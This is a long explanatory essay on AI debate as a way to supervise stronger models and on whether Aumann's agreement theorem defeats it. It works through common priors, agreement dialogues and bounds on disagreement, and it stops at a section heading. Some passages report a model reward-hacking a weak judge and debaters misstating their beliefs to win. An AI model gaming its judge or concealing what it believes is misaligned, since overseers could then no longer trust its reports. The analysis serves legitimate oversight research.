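# When debate between AI systems informs a judge: common priors, agreement and disagreement

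## Debate before a judge, and why shared beliefs seem to defeat it

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems that know more, or reason better, than the people in charge of them. Two AI systems, the debaters, argue for opposing answers to a question. A judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model, reads the exchange and picks the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed the method in *AI safety via debate*, mainly as a way to train AI systems. They hoped that a system that learns to win such debates would learn to give honest answers.

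In 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that two ideally rational reasoners who start from the same assumptions cannot knowingly disagree. The two debaters are often copies of one model, so they seem to be the clearest case of reasoners with the same assumptions. If they cannot disagree, it is hard to see what a judge could learn from their debate.

### The protocol

In its simplest form the game of Irving and colleagues has five steps.

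1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and decides who won.
5. The game is zero-sum, meaning that one side's gain is exactly the other's loss, so each debater does whatever makes its own victory most likely.

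Their example is a question about where to go on vacation. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one side has nothing left to say that could change the judge's mind. The debaters follow a single line of objection and reply instead of listing every consideration for and against every destination. If Alice switched to Hawaii, she would lose, because she would be conceding that Bali was a better choice than Alaska.

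We want such a game because the judge often cannot check an answer directly. Irving and colleagues start from easier cases. Sometimes a person can demonstrate the right behaviour for a system to imitate. Sometimes a person cannot perform the task but can recognise success, as when a simulated robot does a backflip. In harder tasks, the answer may have a flaw too subtle for the person to notice. For example, a novice shown a strong Go program's move cannot tell whether it is good. But the novice can ask a second copy of the program for a countermove, then the first copy for a reply, and so on until the game ends and the novice only has to count the score. The hope for debate in ordinary language rests on a similar asymmetry. The central claim of the 2018 proposal is that, in debate, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. An analogy with complexity theory suggests how hard a question a limited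 judge might be able to decide with such help, but Irving and colleagues treat the claim as an empirical matter that could hold in some settings and fail in others.

The debaters also have to be about equally strong, since a much stronger Alice might tell lies that Bob cannot refute. Irving and colleagues get this balance through self-play, in which the same model plays both sides.

Researchers still train debaters this way. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, had a single Google model play Alice, who solves a mathematics problem, and Bob, who criticises the solution. A weaker model, which the training never changes, votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is right. If six votes go to Alice, she receives 0.75 and Bob 0.25, and both results feed back into the same weights. (The two rewards add up to one instead of zero, which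 makes no difference to the best strategies.)

### Priors, posteriors and common knowledge

The objection comes from the theory of Bayesian reasoning. A Bayesian reasoner starts with a probability for every claim, called the prior, and revises it by Bayes' rule when evidence comes in. The revised probability is called the posterior.

Suppose a program may contain a bug, and two reasoners, A and B, each run one test on it. A test fails with probability 80% if the bug is there and 20% if it is not. Before testing, both assign the bug a probability of 50%, which is their prior. A's test fails and B's passes, so by Bayes' rule A moves to 80% and B moves to 20%. They disagree only because they saw different results. If B had seen A's result instead, B would also have moved to 80%. Reasoners have a common prior if they would always assign the same probabilities given the same information.

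Common knowledge requires more than each side knowing the other's figure. Suppose A secretly reads B's figure in B's notebook, and B secretly reads A's. Each knows the other's figure, but neither knows that the other knows. If they say the figures aloud in the same room, then each knows them, each knows that the other knows them, each knows that the other knows that, and so on without end. In this example, the announcement ends the disagreement. B hears "80%" and infers that A's test failed. A hears "20%" and infers that B's test passed. The failure and the pass cancel out, so A and B both return to 50%.

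### Two measures of an informative debate

A debate is informative if its transcript raises the judge's chance of a correct verdict. The size of that gain is the most direct measure of how informative the debate is. A judge who starts at 50% on the bug and learns one test result from a truthful transcript will give the right verdict 80% of the time, a gain of 30 percentage points.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, measured the gain by asking people to choose between two statements on an unfamiliar scientific or technological subject, before and after showing them a debate. Accuracy rose from 41.3%, somewhat worse than guessing, to 57.6%. With the AI model Claude Sonnet 4 as judge, accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although a drop of that size could still be chance (p = 0.068).

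"Without the debate" can mean more than one thing, though. Carro and colleagues compared their judges' opinions after debate with the same judges' earlier opinions. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, compared debate with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for its answer before the judge. The second comparison is stricter, and it is the one that tests the objection that a second copy of an AI system adds nothing to what a judge can learn from one.

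The other measure comes from information theory, and Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, apply it to debate. Write $Y$ for the right answer, $M$ for the transcript and $X_0$ for everything the judge had before the debate. The mutual information between answer and transcript, given what the judge already had, is

$$I(Y;M\mid X_0)=H(Y\mid X_0)-H(Y\mid X_0,M),$$

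where $H$ is the judge's average remaining uncertainty, in bits. (An even chance between two answers is one bit of uncertainty.) If the quantity is zero, the transcript leaves an ideal judge's probabilities exactly where they were, and no such judge can gain from reading it.

A transcript can give the judge more information without making the judge more accurate, as the bug example shows. A transcript with one test result carries about 0.28 bits, and one with both results carries about 0.46 bits. Yet the judge's accuracy stays at 80%, because the judge is right 94% of the time when the results agree but can only guess in the 32% of cases where they conflict. An ideal judge therefore needs information to become more accurate, but information doesn't guarantee a gain. Real judges, whether people or models, may also read a transcript badly. Chen and colleagues point out that competitive debate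 can for this reason leave a judge worse off than a single system would.

### Sincere disagreement and assigned opposition

Two debaters can argue against each other without disagreeing. They sincerely disagree when they hold different probabilities, like A's 80% and B's 20%. In assigned opposition, the rules or rewards make them take opposite sides, whatever they believe.

The 2018 proposal let the debaters choose their answers, and they could even choose the same one. Irving and colleagues counted it as an advantage that nobody has to lie. In their own first experiment, however, they assigned one player to be honest and the other to lie, and many later experiments have also assigned sides. A 2026 study by Carro and colleagues illustrates the worry that copies of a model will agree. Both debaters were Claude Opus 4.5, with one assigned to defend the true statement and the other the false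 one. The researchers required every argument to fit a consistent general position, because they feared that two debaters trained to be truthful would otherwise drift into a shared view and merely word it differently.

*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) points out that a debater who is given the correct answer need not believe it, and that one who sincerely believes the wrong answer could defend it just as well as its opponent defends the right one. Even if lying is harder than telling the truth, that would not help the judge in such a case, because neither debater would be lying.

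Some designs come closer to sincerity. In the debates that Elasky and colleagues ran, one model proposes a solution and a critic decides whether to agree. The two can win or lose together, so the critic has no built-in reason to object. Bob, in Kenton and colleagues' experiment, is a mixed case because one version of his instructions told him to confirm correct solutions, but his reward still rose with every vote against Alice.

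### The argument against debate

With these terms in hand, the objection can take the form of a numbered argument.

1. The debaters reason as Bayesians.
2. They share a prior.
3. Their opinions become common knowledge as they talk.
4. So sincere disagreement between them cannot last.
5. A judge learns only from sincere disagreement that lasts.
6. So debate adds nothing to asking one system.

Premise 4 applies Aumann's agreement theorem to the first three. Under the second measure of informativeness, if $X_0$ already includes one system's answer and its reasons, the conclusion (6) means that $I(Y;M\mid X_0)=0$.

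Self-play makes the argument look strong. Two debaters with the same weights would seem to satisfy premise 2 about as well as any pair could, and each reads everything the other writes, which suggests that premise 3 holds too. Irving and colleagues considered giving each debater access to the other's activations, the internal numbers a model computes on the way to its output, and described the result as one agent competing against itself. With that access, neither debater would know much that the other didn't.

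Premise 5 rests on the idea that disagreement between well-informed people is a sign that one of them knows something the other doesn't. In *Can AI Agents Agree to Disagree?*, Konigsberg attributes the value of peer review and adversarial trials to this signal of unshared evidence. Konigsberg then reaches a conclusion close to 6 by a different argument. On this account, language models have no beliefs, so premise 1 fails and the theorem does not apply to them. But their disagreements are empty for the same reason, and when two of them argue assigned sides, the judge sees only the effect of an instruction. Denying premise 1 therefore does not by itself show that debate can inform a judge. Konigsberg does not call debate useless, however, since it may raise considerations that a single system would not have produced.

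### Which premises are open to doubt

All of the premises are open to doubt, in different degrees. A Bayesian gives the same answer to a question however it is worded. The 2025 study by Carro and colleagues put 300 moral and opinion questions to four language models and kept only the 145 on which every model held its position when the wording changed. This figure exaggerates the problem for any single model, because such questions are the least likely to have stable answers and one inconsistent model out of four was enough to exclude a question. It is still a reason not to take premise 1 for granted. Limited computing power is a separate problem, because two reasoners with the same evidence may disagree when neither has had time to work out what it implies.

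Premise 2 looks safest for copies of one model and weak for models from different developers. Konigsberg grants that identical weights are as near to a common prior as a language model can get, but holds that the condition fails "trivially" for any two distinct models. *TRACE* (2026), a paper on making the reasoning of AI agents auditable, treats applying the theorem to debates between language models as a modelling assumption. It describes even copies of one base model as strongly correlated sources that only approximate a common prior. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2025), which studies how much communication agreement takes, classes debate as a framework that needs no common prior. It also says that debate requires the two debaters to agree exactly, which does not fit the 2018 protocol well, because the debaters may still disagree when that game ends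 with a verdict.

Premise 3 depends on what the debaters make public. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a survey of research directions, states Aumann's theorem and then raises the question of how anyone could establish common knowledge of posteriors. A debate transcript makes statements common knowledge, but a debater rewarded for winning has no particular reason to state its opinion. In Kenton and colleagues' training runs, each debater also reasons before it speaks, and neither the opponent nor the judge sees that reasoning. Scott Aaronson, the computer scientist who wrote *The Complexity of Agreement*, mentions that one way people might escape the theorem is by defending opinions for sport, as high-school debaters do.

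Premise 5 may be the most open to challenge. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) models debate as a game in which chance draws a state of the world from a prior and shows it to both debaters. They have nothing left to disagree about, but their rewards are opposed and the judge has not seen the world. Each therefore has a motive to reveal facts that hurt the other's answer, and the judge may learn from those facts. How much the judge learns depends on whether it can trust what the debaters reveal. Irving and colleagues give a coin toss as the limiting case, because nobody can usefully debate whether the coin came up heads if no one ever shows the coin.

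The last step, that debate adds nothing to asking one system, also assumes that the system would tell the judge what it knows when asked alone. Kenton and colleagues trained a single model, with no opponent, to satisfy their weaker judge. Its reward kept rising while the share of its answers that were correct fell, because it was learning to exploit the judge's mistakes.

Several of these doubts are on the research agenda of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. UK AISI's *Research Areas in Economic Theory and Game Theory* (August 2025) is part of the Alignment Project, a research fund of over £15 million. It lists the questions of how debate fares when AI systems choose strategically what to reveal, and under which assumptions it then fails, which bear on premises 3 and 5. Another question concerns premise 1. Most theoretical work on debate treats limited rationality as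 a shortage of computing power, and the institute wants to know whether other models of it would lead to different equilibria, which are sets of strategies where no player gains by being the only one to change. The institute also asks what exactly "independent" should mean in proposals that rely on independent AI models to check one another. Two copies of one model with different instructions are independent in the sense that neither writes the other's output, but they may still make the same mistakes.

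## The agreement theorem and how two reasoners talk their way to it

Premise 4 in the argument against debate is that sincere disagreement between the debaters cannot last. Aumann's theorem is not enough to support this, because it covers only reasoners whose posteriors are already common knowledge. In 1982 the economists John Geanakoplos and Herakles Polemarchakis described how posteriors can become common knowledge. The two reasoners tell each other their probabilities, revise them, and repeat until the figures match.

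### States, partitions and the meet

*Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976) starts from a set of possible states of the world, exactly one of which is true. The common prior gives each state a probability. An event is a set of states, and it happens if the true state is in the set.

A reasoner's knowledge takes the form of a partition, which divides the states into cells that do not overlap. The reasoner learns only which cell contains the true state. In an example from *Common Knowledge and Aumann's Agreement Theorem* (Aaronson, 2015), a person is equally likely to be an old man, an old woman, a young man or a young woman. A learns the person's sex, and B learns whether the person is young or old. If the person is an old woman, A's cell is {old woman, young woman} and B's is {old woman, old man}. A is certain that the person is a woman, while B assigns that a probability of 50%.

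In general, write $P_A(\omega)$ for A's cell when the true state is $\omega$. A's posterior for an event $E$ is the share of that cell's probability that lies in $E$:

$$q_A(\omega)=\frac{\Pr(E\cap P_A(\omega))}{\Pr(P_A(\omega))}.$$

B's posterior $q_B(\omega)$ has the same form, with B's cell and the same prior $\Pr$.

We can find what is common knowledge by starting with A's cell at the true state. We add every state that B would consider possible at any state in that cell, then every state that A would consider possible at any of those, and continue until there are no new states to add. The resulting set is the true state's cell in the meet, which is the finest partition each of whose cells is a union of A-cells and also a union of B-cells. An event is common knowledge exactly when it contains that cell. In Aaronson's example, this process soon reaches all four kinds of person, so the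 only common knowledge is what A and B both knew before they learned anything.

### The theorem and its proof

Suppose A and B have the same prior, and at the true state it is common knowledge that A's posterior for $E$ is $a$ and B's is $b$. Aumann's theorem is that $a=b$.

For the proof, let $M$ be the meet's cell around the true state. It consists of whole A-cells, and A's posterior is $a$ in every one of them, because otherwise the value $a$ would not be common knowledge. So $E$ takes up a fraction $a$ of each of these cells, and therefore a fraction $a$ of $M$ as a whole:

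$$\Pr(E\cap M)=a\,\Pr(M).$$

But $M$ also consists of whole B-cells, and $E$ takes up a fraction $b$ of each of those. Hence $\Pr(E\cap M)=b\,\Pr(M)$, and $a=b$.

This completes the argument, which Aumann published "with some diffidence" because it is trivial once the framework is in place. The common prior matters at the last step, where both fractions use the same $\Pr$. A and B can have entirely different evidence, and neither has to know the other's.

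The two reasoners must know each other's partitions to interpret each other's stated probabilities. Aumann argues that this assumption loses no generality, since a full description of a state includes how each person gets information in it. In practice the requirement is demanding. A forum post, *Probability Space & Aumann Agreement*, points out that each reasoner must know the other's partition exactly, and that one mistake spoils every later step. It would usually be easier for the two to tell each other what they had seen.

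### Nine states and four announcements

Take nine equally likely states, numbered 1 to 9. A's cells are {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6} and {7, 8, 9}. B's cells are {1, 2, 3, 4}, {5, 6, 7, 8} and {9}. The event is {3, 4} and the true state is 1, so the event has not happened, though neither reasoner knows that. They take turns announcing their posteriors.

| Step | Speaker | Announcement | States it rules out | States left |
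|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1/3 | 7, 8, 9 | 1 to 6 |
| 2 | B | 1/2 | 5, 6 | 1 to 4 |
| 3 | A | 1/3 | 4 | 1 to 3 |
| 4 | B | 1/3 | none | 1 to 3 |

1. A knows that the state is 1, 2 or 3. One of these is in the event, so A announces 1/3. A would have said the same in the cell {4, 5, 6}, but would have said 0 in {7, 8, 9}. Anyone listening can cross off 7, 8 and 9.
2. B knows that the state is 1, 2, 3 or 4, and announces 1/2. If the state were 5 or 6, B would have started with {5, 6, 7, 8}, crossed off 7 and 8, and announced 0. So 5 and 6 go.
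3. A still says 1/3. If the state were 4, A would have started with {4, 5, 6}, crossed off 5 and 6, and been certain of the event. So 4 goes.
4. B now has only 1, 2 and 3 left, and moves to 1/3.

It is now common knowledge that the state is 1, 2 or 3, and they agree.

Each of them knew the other's figure before anyone spoke. A knew that B's cell was {1, 2, 3, 4}, so that B was at 1/2. B did not know whether A's cell was {1, 2, 3} or {4, 5, 6}, but both give 1/3. They knew that they disagreed, and by how much, but this was not enough to make them agree. Aumann makes the same point with four states. B thought the state might be 4, in which case A would have thought it might be 6, in which case B would have thought it might be 8, and so on to 9. So the meet had a single cell containing all nine states. The first two announcements broke this chain, even though each reasoner already expected the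 other's figure.

The third announcement is the first to provide new information. Just before it, B gave a probability of 3/4 to hearing "1/3" again and 1/4 to hearing "1". The average of the two possible announcements, weighted by those probabilities, is 1/2, which was B's own opinion at the time. *The Complexity of Agreement* uses a general result, due to the economist Robin Hanson, that a reasoner who has just announced a probability should expect the other's next figure to equal it on average. Suppose Bob puts the chance of useful quantum computers by 2050 at 5%, and Alice replies that it is 90%. Alice should expect Bob's next figure to be 90% on average, perhaps a little above or below, rather than a polite move to 10% or 15%. *We Can't Disagree Forever*, a forum review of the 1982 paper under the same title, contrasts this with haggling, where people split the difference. Here, each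 party works out what the other must have seen to hold that opinion.

A judge who shares the prior, has no evidence and hears only the announcements starts at 2/9 and then moves to 1/3, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/3, adopting each figure as it is announced. If the true state had been 4, A would have said 1/3, B would have said 1/2, and A would then have said 1, leaving the judge certain and correct. Asked once and alone, A would have left the judge at 1/3 and B would have left the judge at 1/2. This counts against premise 5, that a judge learns only from sincere disagreement that lasts, because the disagreement ends within three announcements and the judge learns from how it ends. The example depends on A and B having different information, though. Two copies of a model with the same partition would state the same figure from the start, and the judge would learn nothing from hearing it a second time.

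### Why the exchange ends, and what it can look like on the way

Aumann expected such exchanges to go on until the posteriors are equal. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved that with finitely many states, the exchanges always end in agreement. Aaronson explains why in his 2015 talk. As long as the opinions differ, an announcement must eventually split one of the listener's cells. Bayesians forget nothing, so split cells never rejoin, and a finite set of states allows only finitely many splits.

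The conversation may take a while and look odd. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (2023), in *Rational Dialogues*, recall from their earlier paper that one party can repeat a figure $c$ and the other a different figure $d$ for any number of rounds before the second suddenly switches to $c$. Their newer theorem shows that any finite list of alternating opinions, however erratic, can be the opening of a rational dialogue under some common prior and some pair of partitions. The one exception is that if either party announces 0 or 1, the other must agree at once. For example, two reasoners could take turns saying 1/4, for four turns in all, and then both switch to 3/4.

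The proof builds the list backwards. It assumes a dialogue that already works from the second opinion onwards, and puts a first opinion $b$ in front of it. To do this, it adds two states to each of the first speaker's cells, one inside the event and one outside it, with probabilities chosen so that the event has probability exactly $b$ in every cell. The first speaker's announcement then reveals nothing. In any of the added states, the second speaker would know that the state was new and whether it was inside the event, and so would announce 1 or 0. An announcement strictly between 0 and 1 therefore rules out the added states, and the original dialogue continues.

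If two systems hold to 80% and 20% for many rounds of a debate, a reader can't conclude that they have different priors, or that either is irrational or insincere. The theorem's assumptions allow such a long disagreement, as long as neither system claims certainty. The disagreement must end eventually, but a debate has a fixed length and may stop first.

### How many messages it takes

*The Complexity of Agreement* proves nearly the opposite of what Aaronson conjectured when he began the work, which was that honest, rational people disagree because agreement would require an absurdly long conversation.

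The trick is to ask for approximate agreement. Let $a$ and $b$ be the current estimates of A and B. They agree to within $\varepsilon$, except with probability $\delta$, if

$$\Pr\big[\,|a-b|>\varepsilon\,\big]\le\delta,$$

where the probability comes from their common prior. If they take turns announcing their estimates, they reach this point after at most

$$\frac{1}{\delta\,\varepsilon^{2}}$$

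messages. For agreement to within 25 percentage points, with probability at least 75%, the bound is 64 messages. For 10 points and 90% it is 1,000.

The formula contains no term for how much A and B know. They might each have ten facts or ten billion. The reason is that an estimate is a single number between 0 and 1, and a serious disagreement forces it to move. Suppose A announces $a$ and B then revises to $b$. Averaged over all the cases in which A would have announced $a$, B's new estimate is also $a$. It follows that the mean squares obey a kind of Pythagorean rule:

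$$\mathbb{E}[b^2]=\mathbb{E}[a^2]+\mathbb{E}[(b-a)^2].$$

If B still differs from A by more than $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $\delta$, the last term is more than $\delta\varepsilon^2$, so each message that leaves them in that much disagreement raises the mean square by more than $\delta\varepsilon^2$. The estimates never exceed 1, so neither does their mean square, and there can be at most $1/(\delta\varepsilon^2)$ such messages. In the nine-state example, the mean squares over all nine states are 2/27, 3/27, 4/27 and 4/27. They increase by 1/27 at a time until the disagreement ends. Aaronson also describes the process as a random walk. The estimates move without bias in steps of about $\varepsilon$, and such a walk reaches 0 or 1 after roughly $1/\varepsilon^2$ steps.

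An exact probability might take endless digits to write down, so counting messages could understate how much A and B must communicate. To keep each message short, Aaronson imagines a third party who, like the judge above, shares the prior and hears every message. A and B can both work out this listener's estimate. The speaker says "high" if their own estimate is more than $\varepsilon/4$ above it, "low" if it is more than $\varepsilon/4$ below, and "medium" otherwise. Each message now takes two bits, and the number of messages is still of order $1/(\delta\varepsilon^2)$. The constant in the proof is 3,072, which Aaronson didn't try to reduce. It raises the guarantee in the 64-message example to almost 200,000 messages. The theorem therefore shows that the amount of communication needed does not grow with how much A and B know, but not that the amount is small.

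Computing a function of two people's information usually takes much more communication than reaching agreement. If each holds a string of $n$ bits, they must exchange about $n$ bits to estimate a typical function of the two strings to within 0.1. Agreement takes less because A and B only have to match each other, and the estimate they settle on may be far from the truth.

The guarantee is also relative to the shared prior. A and B both start the conversation expecting to agree, but if the actual world is one their prior considers very unlikely, the theorem doesn't guarantee that they will. Aaronson guarantees near-agreement only at some step. He notes that there might be perverse cases in which the two almost agree for a long time and then disagree violently at the next message.

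In some cases, simply announcing estimates takes almost $1/\varepsilon^2$ messages, while a cleverer exchange takes two. One consequence for debate is that two honest debaters with a common prior could not explain a lasting disagreement by saying that they know too much to reach agreement in the time available.

### When common knowledge is only approximate

Common knowledge is a strict condition. If each party thinks there is a small chance that the other misread the last message, the infinite chain of each knowing that the other knows breaks. One might worry that the theorem then places no limit on how much they can disagree.

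The agreement theorem still holds approximately when common knowledge is replaced by a weaker condition, common $p$-belief, which Dov Monderer and Dov Samet proposed in 1989. A reasoner $p$-believes something when they give it a probability of at least $p$. An event is common $p$-belief if everyone $p$-believes it, everyone $p$-believes that everyone $p$-believes it, and so on. Monderer and Samet bounded how far apart the posteriors can be when they are common $p$-belief, and the bound shrinks to zero as $p$ approaches 1. *Feasible Joint Posterior Beliefs* (Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues, 2020) cites a simple version by Zvika Neeman, in which the posteriors differ by at most $1-p$. With $p$ at 95%, they differ by at most five percentage points.

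The nine-state example satisfies Neeman's bound. Before anyone speaks, A's posterior is 1/3 and B's is 1/2. Both reasoners know both figures, but B assigns a probability of only 3/4 to A's being in the cell {1, 2, 3}, where A knows them. At every higher level of belief about each other's beliefs, their confidence stays at or above 3/4, so the two posteriors are common 75%-belief. The bound then allows a gap of up to 1/4, and the actual gap is 1/6.

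Premise 3, that the debaters' opinions become common knowledge, can therefore be slightly false without weakening the argument against debate much. The argument is seriously weakened only if the premise is far from true, as it might be if debaters conceal what they think.

### How far apart two reasoners can be before they talk

A common prior also limits how often A's and B's beliefs can end up far apart, whatever evidence each of them gets and even if they never communicate.

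Suppose A gives an event a probability of at most 10% and B gives it at least 90%. Whether or not the event happens, one of them gave the actual outcome at most 10%. A Bayesian's probabilities are right on average by the Bayesian's own prior, so when A is that confident, A is wrong at most 10% of the time, and the same is true of B. The probability of a disagreement this extreme is therefore at most the sum of the two, or 20%.

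Burdzy and Pitman (2019) give a general form of this argument in *Bounds on the Probability of Radically Different Opinions*. For $\delta$ below 1/2, the probability that the two posteriors differ by $1-\delta$ or more is at most $2\delta$. They also describe a case where this probability equals $2\delta/(1+\delta)$, and report a much longer proof, by Burdzy and Soumik Pal, that this is the maximum.

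| Gap between the posteriors | Highest possible probability |
|---|---|
| 50 points or more | 100% |
| 60 points or more | 57% |
| 75 points or more | 40% |
| 90 points or more | 18% |
| 99 points or more | 2% |

The 18% comes from a setting with eleven equally likely states, where the event is states 1 to 9. A learns only whether the state is 11, and B learns only whether it is 10. In states 1 to 9, both give the event a probability of 90%. In state 11, A drops to 0 while B stays at 90%, and in state 10, B drops to 0 while A stays at 90%. So they are 90 points apart in two of the eleven states, or about 18% of the time.

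The first row of the table is easy to arrange. If the event has an even chance, A learns the answer and B learns nothing, then A is always at 0 or 1 and B is always at 1/2. This arrangement also gives the largest average gap. Burdzy and Pitman show that if the prior probability of the event is $\pi$, the average gap is at most $2\pi(1-\pi)$, which is never more than 50 points. Arieli and colleagues find that the same arrangement maximises the average squared gap, at $\pi(1-\pi)$. *A Population's Feasible Posterior Beliefs* (Arieli and Babichenko, 2022) extends the squared-gap result to larger groups, showing that a population of Bayesians is most polarised on that measure when half of it knows the truth and the other half has learned nothing. By these measures, the widest gaps come from unequal knowledge rather than from disagreement between two experts.

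What about two well-informed reasoners? Arieli and colleagues cover them with a version of Aumann's theorem that drops common knowledge altogether. Let $G$ be any set made of whole A-cells and $H$ any set made of whole B-cells. Write $1_G$ for a quantity that is 1 when the state is in $G$ and 0 otherwise, and likewise $1_H$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[q_A 1_G]-\mathbb{E}[q_B 1_H]\;\le\;\Pr(G\text{ but not }H).$$

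The left side is $\Pr(E\cap G)-\Pr(E\cap H)$, and this difference can't exceed the probability of the part of $G$ that lies outside $H$. The same holds with A and B swapped. If $G$ and $H$ are the same set, that set is common knowledge whenever the state is in it. Both right-hand sides are then zero, so the average opinions must be equal, which is Aumann's theorem. If $G$ and $H$ differ but overlap a great deal, the opinions must be close.

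When the evidence is symmetric, the inequality limits how often the two reasoners can land on opposite sides. Suppose they start from an even chance and each ends up at either $r$ or $1-r$, equally often. Let $G$ be the states where A is at $r$ and $H$ those where B is at $1-r$. The inequality then implies that A and B must land on the same side at least $2r-1$ of the time. In the example of the program that may contain a bug, where each test is 80% reliable, they were on opposite sides in 32% of cases. No other way of distributing evidence of that strength could have raised this above 40%. With posteriors of 95% and 5%, the maximum is 10%.

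Weaker opinions leave more room for disagreement. When $r$ is 2/3, the reasoners can be on opposite sides two times out of three. Each then leans one way and thinks the other probably leans the opposite way, and both are rational. Once they say so, their opinions start to change.

These limits help distinguish sincere disagreement from assigned opposition. If two debaters with a common prior take opposite sides on every question, each professing at least 90% confidence, then by their own prior both can be sincere in at most a fifth of their debates. This limit applies across all the questions they might face. If a researcher selects only questions on which the debaters differ, the share of debates in which both are sincere can be arbitrarily high.

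### The verdict as a bet

In 1982 Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey published a theorem about trade that is closely related to Aumann's. If traders share a prior, are risk-averse or risk-neutral, and have already made every exchange that would benefit them all, then new private information gives them no reason to trade. If it is common knowledge that everyone is willing to accept some deal, nobody strictly gains by it. Aaronson gives the example of a stock offered at $50. Someone's wish to sell at that price suggests that they know something bad about the stock, so the buyer should no longer want it.

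For a simple bet, the proof uses the same averaging argument. Suppose B pays A an amount $X$, which may be negative. If it is common knowledge that A expects to gain, then $X$ has a positive average in every A-cell within the meet's cell, and therefore over the whole of the meet's cell. If it is common knowledge that B expects to gain, $X$ has a negative average over the same set, so it cannot be common knowledge that both expect to gain.

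A zero-sum debate is a bet on the verdict. Let $a$ be A's probability that A will win and $b$ be B's probability that B will win. One of them must win, so B's probability that A will win is $1-b$. If these opinions are common knowledge, Aumann's theorem gives $a=1-b$, or

$$a+b=1.$$

So if A expects to win 70% of the time, B expects to win 30% of the time. Even if the exact figures stay private, it cannot be common knowledge that both are above one half. *A Belief-Based Characterization of Reduced-Form Auctions* (2023) extends the agreement theorem to any number of contestants, each with a posterior probability of winning. One consequence is that these probabilities cannot all rise and fall together. For instance, they can't always be identical while ranging evenly from 0 to 1.

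Both sides can still privately expect to win. Suppose the two program testers from before, with their conflicting results, enter a contest in which A argues that there is a bug, B argues that there isn't, and the judge will eventually find out. Each expects to win with probability 80%. But if each could decline the contest, seeing the other accept would have the same effect as hearing the other's probability. Both would return to 50%, and neither would have anything to gain from the contest.

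### Why the debaters argue anyway

Unlike traders, debaters cannot decline to take part, because the people who run the protocol put them in the game and reward them according to the verdict. A debater that gives itself a 10% chance of winning therefore still does better to argue well than to fall silent, just as a chess player with Black still looks for the best moves when both players agree that White has a 60% chance. The no-trade theorem limits what the two debaters can expect from the contest, but not how hard they try or what their efforts bring to the judge's attention.

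The bet is also on the verdict rather than the answer. Two debaters may agree that the answer is almost certainly Alaska and that this judge is as likely as not to choose Bali. The agreement theorem applies to each opinion separately, and neither opinion measures how much the judge will learn.

The exchange also depends on honesty. Aumann's condition for announced posteriors to become common knowledge is that the two people "trust each other", and Aaronson, replying to a reader of his talk, confirms that common knowledge of honesty and rationality is a background assumption. A debater who wants to win has no reason to meet that condition. If B privately thinks its answer has a 30% chance of being right, announcing 30% would lose B the debate, so B might announce 90% instead. But A knows that B would say 90% whether or not B believed it, so neither A nor the judge learns anything from the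 announcement. The nine-state exchange would fail at its first step. A and B could then keep different posteriors through any number of rounds, even with the same prior and faultless reasoning, because premise 3 is false.

Two copies of a model with exactly the same information have the same partition, so each can work out the other's posterior without being told, and lying about it would mislead only the judge. Aumann's theorem applies to them before the debate begins, so any opposition between them must come from their rewards or instructions.

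## When agreement reflects all the evidence and when it does not

Two honest reasoners with a common prior end up agreeing, but the agreement theorem does not establish how much of their evidence the agreed figure reflects. In the nine-state example, A and B always end at the figure they would have reached by showing each other their cells. Other pairs agree sooner and learn less from each other, so a judge who listens to them also learns less than they know between them.

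### Two coins

Suppose A and B each toss a fair coin and look only at their own. Whatever A sees, B's coin is equally likely to match it or differ, so A's probability that the coins landed differently is 1/2. The same is true for B. Both probabilities are therefore common knowledge before anyone speaks. A and B agree at once, and a judge who hears them say "1/2" for any number of rounds stays at 1/2, even though the two results together would show whether the coins landed differently.

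Kong and Schoenebeck (2022), in *False Consensus, Information Theory, and Prediction Markets*, call this outcome a false consensus, because the probability A and B agree on differs from the one they would reach by pooling their information. Two debaters who pool everything they know can still agree on something untrue if their evidence is misleading, but that is not a false consensus in this sense.

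The trouble arises because A and B exchange only opinions. If either said what its coin showed, the other would know the answer. Debaters are free to share evidence like this, but they have to realise that it matters, and a debater rewarded for winning may prefer to withhold it.

The example is also sensitive to small changes in its assumptions. Suppose everyone knows that A's coin lands heads 60% of the time. A still says 50%, because B's coin is fair. But B now says 60% after seeing tails and 40% after seeing heads, which reveals how B's coin landed. A then knows the answer and announces 0% or 100%. A judge would be right half the time after asking only A, 60% of the time after asking only B, and always after hearing all three announcements. However, if A's coin lands heads only 52% of the time and the debaters round to the nearest ten points, B says 50% either way, and the consensus is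 false again.

### Two signals that are each right 70% of the time

Now let each debater see a signal about a yes-or-no question with even odds. Each signal is right 70% of the time, and the errors are independent, as with the two tests of the program that may contain a bug. A announces 70% or 30%, which reveals A's signal, and B combines it with B's own. If both point to yes, the probability is

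$$\frac{0.7\times0.7}{0.7\times0.7+0.3\times0.3}=\frac{0.49}{0.58}\approx 84\%.$$

If the two signals conflict, B says 50%. Either way, A and the judge can work out B's signal from B's figure, so after A and B have each made one announcement, all three hold the pooled probability.

As with the program tests, the second signal does not change the judge's accuracy, which here stays at 70%. B does add a warning about the 42% of questions on which the signals conflict, which is useful if the judge can set those questions aside. A third debater with an equally good signal would raise the judge's accuracy to 78%.

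### Substitutes and complements

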